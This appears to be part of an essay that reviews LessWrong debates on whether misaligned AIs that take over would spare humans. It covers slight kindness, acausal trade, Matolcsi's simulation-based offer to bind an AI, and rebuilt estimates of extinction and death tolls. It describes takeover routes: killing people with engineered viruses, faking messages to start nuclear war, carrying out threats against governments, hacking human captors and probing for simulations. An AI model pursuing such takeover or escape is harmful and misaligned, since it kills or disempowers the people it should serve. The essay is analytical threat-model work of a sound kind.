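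That answer fails only if the AI stops giving any special weight to those who already exist, which a mind could do while remaining benevolent in other ways. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, an essay on extrapolated volition, argues that the vast majority of humans, including bad actors, would want to create a world full of flourishing beings. Those beings might be copies of the person doing the reflecting, that person's children, or strange new minds. Such a world could be wonderful and contain nobody alive today. Habryka hasn't shown that an AI's concern would shift this way. Christiano's confidence about humans doesn't rule it out, though, because an AI would start from different values and might revise them by different rules.

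Competition among AIs could also eliminate kindness, even without any reflection. In a later discussion, Eli Tyre imagined AIs building more AIs over many generations, with those best at seizing resources becoming the most common. He thought a slight concern for humans would be especially easy to lose. Greenblatt replied that an AI could keep the concern and still do whatever was needed to hold on to power, so competition need not remove it, even if an all-out race could leave too few resources to act on it.

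### A share of everything, or the best use of each galaxy

Two AIs that both care slightly about humans could treat them in opposite ways. Suppose an AI could reach 20 billion galaxies, and sparing humanity would delay its expansion by a month, causing it to lose about a quarter of a galaxy.

The more generous AI reserves a billionth of its resources for humans. That comes to 20 galaxies, 80 times the 0.25 galaxies it would lose to the delay. The other AI has no such reserve and puts each galaxy to the use it values most. If it values human survival as much as 0.01 galaxies of its favourite thing, it won't give up 0.25 galaxies to spare humanity, even though it would have 20 billion left.

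In general, if there are N galaxies and the delay loses a fraction f of them, sparing humanity costs fN galaxies. An AI that reserves a share w has wN to spend, so it can pay whenever

wN > fN, or simply w > f

and the size of the universe cancels out. An AI that values human survival at a fixed h galaxies pays only if

h > fN

This is less likely the larger the universe is. Christiano's argument starts from the small fraction of its resources that an AI would lose by keeping humans alive, but that fraction is irrelevant for an AI of this sort.

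A commenter on Greenblatt's post thought it had things backwards, and that a small motive should count for nothing unless the AI had some extra feature that made it count. If peaches are worth $5 to you and apples 5 cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. You would buy some apples too if you wanted variety or got tired of peaches, but then your reason would be the wish for variety.

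Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant caring enough to allocate between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, however many galaxies that came to. He wasn't assuming a taste for variety or diminishing returns. He called the attitude to apples a slight preference, and agreed that a preference like that would not save anyone. He argued that the stronger kind of caring is natural, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy.

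Humans are often insensitive to scale, and feel about as strongly about two thousand drowning birds as about two hundred thousand. Another commenter thought it was bonkers to expect the same of a superintelligence, because a mind that made this mistake everywhere would be bad at many other things.

But an agent can reserve a share without misjudging scale. A city that spends 1% of its building budget on public art can know exactly how many bridges the money would have bought. The people in Greenblatt's example who refuse to kill everyone for a galaxy may instead have a rule against mass murder, which they don't reconsider whenever the prize gets bigger, rather than a share set aside for humanity. An AI with a rule like that would spare people too, and Greenblatt had said that an AI's preferences might not be only about how matter ends up arranged. But there is very little reason to predict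 that an AI would have either a reserved share or such a rule. No training task involves handing out galaxies, so training might produce an AI that would treat the billionth galaxy just like the first, or one that would not, and its developers would see no difference.

Even a reserved share might not reach humans. One commenter suggested that an AI could care just as much about a huge number of other things. If it divided a billionth of its resources equally among a million causes, each would get 10⁻¹⁵ of the total, and a month's delay would lose the AI more than ten thousand times that. Greenblatt also pointed out that people and organisations hardly ever get around to their smallest priorities, however few resources they require, and an AI might not either. He considered this plausible but unlikely, since an AI carrying out a huge industrial expansion might be better placed to attend to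 small things.

An AI that does look for the best use of each block of matter would find keeping people alive a poor one. One commenter estimated that an 80-kilogram human would need about a hundred times that weight in matter to live comfortably. At the highest density of computation the commenter thought achievable, the same matter could perform about 10³⁹ operations in one second, roughly as many as all the computers now on Earth could perform in three billion years. The commenter still expected most AIs to prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, but to prefer using the matter for a computer over either.

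### If kindness, why not cruelty?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about decision theory on LessWrong, asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of some nastier human preference, such as wanting to watch its enemies suffer or to exercise arbitrary power over others. He said he was very confused about the philosophy, but thought that, purely selfishly, he might prefer that a misaligned AI kill everyone, leaving him to take his chances on copies of himself continuing elsewhere in the multiverse.

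Christiano replied that he had set this possibility aside from the start. He had been arguing against the claim that an AI would be so indifferent to humans that it would use them for their atoms. He found it entirely plausible that an AI would have preferences about humans that conflicted with what humans want.

That position is consistent, but it means that needing few resources to spare humanity isn't in itself good news. The 800 gigawatts that keep eight billion bodies running would support miserable lives as easily as happy ones. Researchers use "spite" for something close to the reverse of Christiano's kindness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines a spiteful agent as one that values frustrating another agent's preferences as an end in itself. Conflict between agents is one of its concerns, because a spiteful agent minds less when a fight destroys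 resources on both sides. After a takeover, an AI would have little left to fight humans over, but it could still frustrate their preferences without a fight.

An AI could also do great harm without malice. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* listed small preferences that training might plausibly leave in an AI, such as wanting Earth to be beautiful, free of cancer, as law-abiding as possible, or full of rewarding work for a personal assistant. An AI that pursued any of these hard enough might kill everyone. If an AI acts on its small motives, why would it act on the one that people want and not on these? Greenblatt answered that he hadn't ignored such motives, and that an AI could ruin Earth for one of them and still keep the humans alive with few resources. He also thought that an AI left by training with a specific concern about living humans would probably endorse something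 more general on reflection.

Developers reward AIs for seeming kind and don't set out to reward sadism, which is some reason to expect more kindness than cruelty. But if selection is too weak to remove a trace of kindness, as Christiano argued, it is also too weak to remove a trace of cruelty. Reflection is no more reliable a way to remove cruelty while keeping kindness. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* gives some hope that cruel people would want good things after enough thought, but anyone who expects an AI to reason its way out of cruelty needs to explain why it wouldn't reason its way out of kindness too.

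Dai also objected to how Christiano wanted people to describe the risk. Christiano had said that a 50% chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone was practically as alarming as a 95% chance, and a much more reasonable guess. Dai found this very puzzling. He thought the 50% figure wasn't alarming enough, because people who heard it, especially alongside a long discussion of kindness, would assume the other half of cases went fairly well. Christiano answered that he objected to the simpler message because it was wrong, not because it was too alarming. He didn't think misaligned AI accounted for most of the risk of astronomical-scale suffering, and he wasn't even sure that misalignment made such suffering more likely.

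## Other reasons to spare or kill, and the estimates

An AI with no kindness might still keep people alive if it got something in return. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guessed that about 60% of the case for an AI having some motive to spare humans comes from trade and 40% from the AI's own preferences.

In the simplest case, an AI that expects to meet an alien civilisation as it spreads through space has a reason to keep some humans, or at least records of their brains, because the aliens might trade for them. Acausal trade requires no meeting: two agents who can't communicate each do the other a favour because they predict one in return. For example, humans who kept control of their own AI might fill a few planets with whatever some other AI wants, if they predict that the other AI spares the humans it defeated.

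### Why decision theory doesn't make an AI generous

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Soares responded to people who hoped that an AI would leave humanity a few stars because clever agents cooperate. The decision theories behind this hope tell an agent to consider how other agents' actions depend on what it will decide. Under the right conditions, two agents that follow them cooperate where ordinary selfish agents would betray each other. Soares pointed out that they cooperate to get more of what they want, so an AI that wants paperclips will cooperate only if that produces more paperclips.

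So humans need to offer something that depends on what the AI later does. Suppose you have the AI locked in a box, and you'll release it in return for half the universe. You study it, decide there is an even chance that it will keep its word, and let it out. But you would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to you. The AI therefore loses nothing by betraying you, and ends up with twice as many paperclips. To tell the honest AI from the treacherous one, you would have to understand its mind so well that you could probably build an aligned AI instead. (Soares expects that in practice the AI would simply hack you.)

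He thought simulations would work no better. An AI could tell reality from anything present-day humans can simulate, because reality contains far more computing power. He also saw no reason why simulators would reward mercy rather than, say, filling the universe with molecular corkscrews. If humans promised to run better simulations later, using resources the AI handed over, the AI would lose by accepting. It would have one universe's worth of paperclips if it kept everything, but only 0.51 if it gave away half and got 1% back. Threatening simulated AIs with misery would fail too, since an agent that gives in to threats attracts more of them.

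### Matolcsi's offer

David Matolcsi thought Soares had refuted only the weak versions of the idea. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), he proposed that humans who do succeed at alignment, and go on to control much of the universe, should do the following:

1. They simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations must be good enough to fool an AI that can take over a world but has not yet built much smarter successors.
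2. When a misaligned AI takes over inside a simulation, they watch what it does. It passes if it prevents rival AIs, leaves people unharmed, and rewrites itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
3. It must rewrite itself before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. Testing for this first counts as failure.
4. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe. One that fails gets, at best, a server to run on.

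A misaligned AI that takes over the real world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Let q be the probability it assigns to being in one. Sparing Earth loses it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if not, so an AI that values all planets equally should spare Earth when

10q > 1 − q, or q > 1/11

An AI in the real world would eventually become confident that nobody was simulating it, but by then it would have bound itself not to hurt anyone.

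This avoids most of Soares's objections. The simulators have the resources of an intergalactic civilisation, and the reward comes from worlds where humans won, not from what the AI gave them. They offer the AI ten planets in return for one. Matolcsi also rules out threats, and wants every AI, including those that fail, to be glad it existed. He sees no need to define human values for the AI, because it only has to predict what the simulators would reward, much as it learned to predict what its trainers would reward.

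A single planet is too low a price, as Matolcsi recognised, because delaying the AI's expansion would lose it far more. He thought the winners could raise the payment to match. Whether they can afford it depends on how often humans win. Suppose a fraction p of civilisations like ours keep control of their AIs and spend a share s of their resources on these payments, while each victorious AI elsewhere would lose a share f by sparing its humans. The payments cover the losses if

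p × s > (1 − p) × f

Matolcsi thought people would readily give as much as a ten-millionth of their resources. At Ord's rate, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion, so humans would need to win about once in 6,000 attempts. But Matolcsi allowed that a year's delay might lose as much as one part in 100 million if aliens were claiming territory in the meantime. In that case, humans would need to win about once in eleven attempts.

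Habryka's main point was that if humans never succeed at alignment, they have nothing to trade. He described this sort of trade as a multiplier on success at alignment, which gives nobody a reason to worry less about failing. Greenblatt replied that more competent aliens might make the trade even if every civilisation like ours fails, though he called that even less good to depend on.

The condition does not include the number of simulations. Soares and Habryka both thought this number irrelevant to an AI that cares about its total supply of paperclips across all worlds, since only the size of the reward would matter. Matolcsi largely agreed, but still wanted many simulations in case the first AI to take over reasons less well and is swayed by the odds of being in one.

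### Would anybody pay, and for what?

Soares doubted that humans win often enough. A person who gives humanity a 20% chance may only be unsure how hard the problem is, and if it is too hard, nearly every version of our civilisation fails. Soares used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which random events split history into branches that are all equally real. If humanity was 75 coin flips away from success, the winning branches would have about 1/2⁷⁵ of the weight of the losing ones, or one part in 4 × 10²². There are roughly that many stars within reach, so the winners could spend everything they had and barely buy the losers a single star.

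Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought chance must matter more than that. Which child a couple conceives is partly random, so chance helps determine who works on AI safety. If decades of random events could hardly change the odds of success, nobody's work could change them much either. Soares agreed that 75 coin flips could change a great deal over fifty years, but replied that survivors from a branch that split off so long ago would mostly be strangers to us and would have a vast number of other lost civilisations to rescue.

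While settling the terms of a bet with Matolcsi, Soares later conceded that he had been wrong to argue that simulators could not direct their compensation accurately enough to real AIs. He also accepted that a non-negligible share of aliens might compensate an AI as part of a bargain rather than on a whim. He still thought that the scheme amounted to an AI selling people to aliens, and that the people sold should expect something weird rather than something nice.

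The winners might also decide not to give up the planets. Matolcsi wanted people to commit now, because he feared that once he and his friends were safe, he would find a better use for ten planets. Dai replied that nothing we do today could bind our future selves, just as you would now ignore a childhood promise to yourself to spend any fortune you made on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought a rich adult would probably honour that promise if it covered only one part in a hundred million of the money. Dai's doubt seems reasonable to me for people who come to value every planet equally, but the scheme needs only a small minority who don't.

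A bigger problem is that the buyers might want different things. One commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested that some aliens would prefer an untouched stored copy of humanity to one that had kept living and changing. Others might be merely curious, or want a pleasant zoo. An AI that has just taken over doesn't know who will be bidding, but with brain scans it can sell to many kinds of buyer and rebuild the solar system later if someone asks for that. Soares similarly argued that sympathisers elsewhere in the multiverse might find it easier to run copies of the dead themselves than to pay an AI not to kill people.

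Greenblatt answered that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something about as bad for humans as death. He expected many buyers to care about what humans want, and keeping people alive would take the AI only slightly more resources than storing scans. That answer is reasonable for kind buyers, but an AI with stored scans can already sell to everyone else, so it gains from keeping people alive only if the kind buyers will offer more for living people. Those buyers can't tell the AI in advance that they will, and Matolcsi admitted that an AI might not take hypothetical simulators seriously.

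### Deaths that slight kindness would not prevent

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano listed three reasons an AI might kill humanity, and thought each more likely than pure indifference. He considered conflict among AIs the most likely. An AI that speeds up its expansion by a few days may take a much larger share at the other AIs' expense, though they would collectively gain almost nothing if they all did so, and it might strip humans of resources to expand faster.

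Another reason was that a fairly weak AI might kill many people to win control. It might carry out threats to make governments back down, or find that it can't make humans harmless in any other way. The third was that the AI might want something that conflicts with human survival. It might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be too impatient to delay its expansion, or not like humans very much.

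Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. People would then avoid a war between AIs, but their fate would depend on what the winning AI wanted.

Greenblatt was persuaded in part by human coups, which usually kill a small fraction of the population. Mass killing provokes resistance, and an AI that is quietly gaining power may do better to avoid it. Several commenters thought the comparison was poor because coup leaders want people to rule over and an AI doesn't. One argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and could remove all these threats with an engineered virus once it had enough robots to manage without people. An AI powerful enough to safely ignore humans would have to have grown very quickly, which is the scenario Greenblatt considers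 less likely.

Another commenter suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war by faking messages between governments. Greenblatt guessed that even a large one would kill less than a quarter of humanity. He accepted that the danger grows with the number of rogue AIs, since only one needs to benefit from a pandemic. He also accepted that failed takeover attempts could kill many people.

An AI that discounts the future steeply has less to gain from a takeover that takes years, so it may be more willing to accept a deal from humans beforehand, which would partly offset the danger of its impatience. Greenblatt thought an AI was unlikely to actively aim to kill people, but he mentioned one disturbing possibility, in which an AI harms people to carry out a threat against someone else who cares about them.

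### Greenblatt's estimate, rebuilt

Greenblatt's estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* all assume that misaligned AIs have taken over. He starts with an 85% chance that they have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether from kindness or trade. He gives a 20% chance that such a motive fails to protect people from industrial expansion, which leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that people survive it. He also gives perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs have a much larger motive, worth over a thousandth of their resources. This lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15% and raises the chance of survival to 72%. The survival estimate rises slightly further because some AIs may not want to expand quickly.

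He concludes that industrial expansion has a 25% chance of killing a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. Its expected death toll is about 30% of people when outcomes where it kills a smaller fraction are included. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill 25% of people, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Hostile aims add an 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction.

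His totals are about 25% for extinction and 50% for the expected share of people killed. Treating the causes as independent comes close to both:

Extinction: 1 − (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96) ≈ 22%

Expected deaths: 1 − (0.70 × 0.75 × 0.94) ≈ 51%

The 0.94 assumes that hostile aims kill 6% of people, halfway between his two figures for them.

By the end of 2025, he had become more pessimistic. In a comment on the post, he put the chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give them enough reason to do so at about 75%, provided that they care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.65 × 0.25), or 84%, close to his original 85%. But he agreed that they are correlated. If humans turned out,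 on reflection, not to care about rescuing strangers, there would be less reason to expect that AIs would care about humans or that anyone would trade with AIs to keep humans alive.

He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to maybe 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at maybe 25%. If the second figure also covers only industrial expansion, it is up from 15%.

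The table shows how much his September totals change when one input is varied. The row without trade is based on the assumption that deaths from industrial expansion rise in proportion to the chance that the AIs have no sufficient motive.

| Change to the inputs | Extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 51% |
| No trade, and a 35% chance of kindness | 43% | 83% |
| Takeover kills 50% of people instead of 25% | 22% | 67% |
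| Hostile aims are twice as likely and as deadly overall | 26% | 54% |

Trade affects the estimate more than any other factor. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's view of kindness but thinks nobody will offer the AI anything in return for sparing humans should expect most people to die. Ruling out trade adds 32 percentage points to the expected death toll, while doubling the deaths from the takeover itself adds 16. Doubling those deaths also needn't make extinction more likely, because a takeover can kill billions without killing everyone.

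In 2026 another LessWrong writer argued that superintelligence is unlikely to kill an intermediate share of humanity. People who could see the oceans about to boil would fight back, and an AI that had to defeat them would probably go on to kill the rest. Fatal airliner crashes are similar, since roughly half kill everyone aboard and few kill an intermediate share. The writer gave a 29% chance of extinction or a few survivors in a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. They estimated that if AI took over, about 89% of people would die on average.

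That last figure follows if the middle group loses half its people and every world with few deaths is one without a takeover: (29 + 4) / 37 = 89%. It depends heavily on the second assumption. If ten of the 63 percentage points were takeovers in which almost nobody died, the figure would fall to 33/47, or 70%.

### What the numbers count

| Estimate, given takeover | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
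| Christiano, 2023 | AIs kill billions | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | AIs kill over 99% of people | 50% |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | AIs kill everyone | About 33% |
| Greenblatt's later edit | AIs kill over half of people | 40% |
| Greenblatt's later edit | AIs kill over 99% of people | 20% |
| Greenblatt, September 2025 | Everyone dies | About 25% |
| Greenblatt, September 2025 | Expected share of people who die | About 50% |
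| LessWrong writer, 2026 | Expected share of people who die | About 89% |

Christiano's 50% and Greenblatt's 50% from 2025 are estimates of different things. A 50% chance that billions die could mean an expected toll well under half of humanity. Matolcsi described Soares and Yudkowsky as telling people that AIs will kill their children with a probability above 90%, a forecast that isn't conditional on a takeover. After much of the argument about trade, Soares's summary was that the AIs will kill us all, with a caveat that aliens might pay for our brain-states. His top suggestion for what to expect after an intelligence explosion was "oblivion".

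Greenblatt and Soares also disagree about who counts as dead. In 2023, Greenblatt did not count people as dead if an AI preserved their brains and later revived them, or if it allowed them an ordinary lifespan but no future civilisation. His 2025 definition of extinction requires every human to die within 300 years because of the takeover. It excludes people who make an informed choice to stop living or to become something very different. Soares would count an AI replacing humanity with an optimised facsimile as killing, and he does not treat a brain scan sold to aliens as an exception to his warning.

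Uploading people without their consent is the hardest case to classify. Greenblatt counts it as death only if the person would still object after reflection. A commenter expected most people to accept it eventually, especially if the alternative was a cramped shelter, but thought most people today would call it closer to death. Matolcsi places it between death and physical survival. He would give an AI ten planets for leaving people physically alive and two for uploading them.

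Greenblatt said that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would make little difference to his estimates, because an AI that wanted to respect people's wishes could keep their bodies alive with only slightly more resources. But in his more pessimistic comment, he said that uncertainty about what counts as extinction accounted for much of his change of mind. He also counts an upload as dead if nobody ever runs it, but he expects an AI with any reason to run the uploads to do so, since it would take hardly any of its resources.
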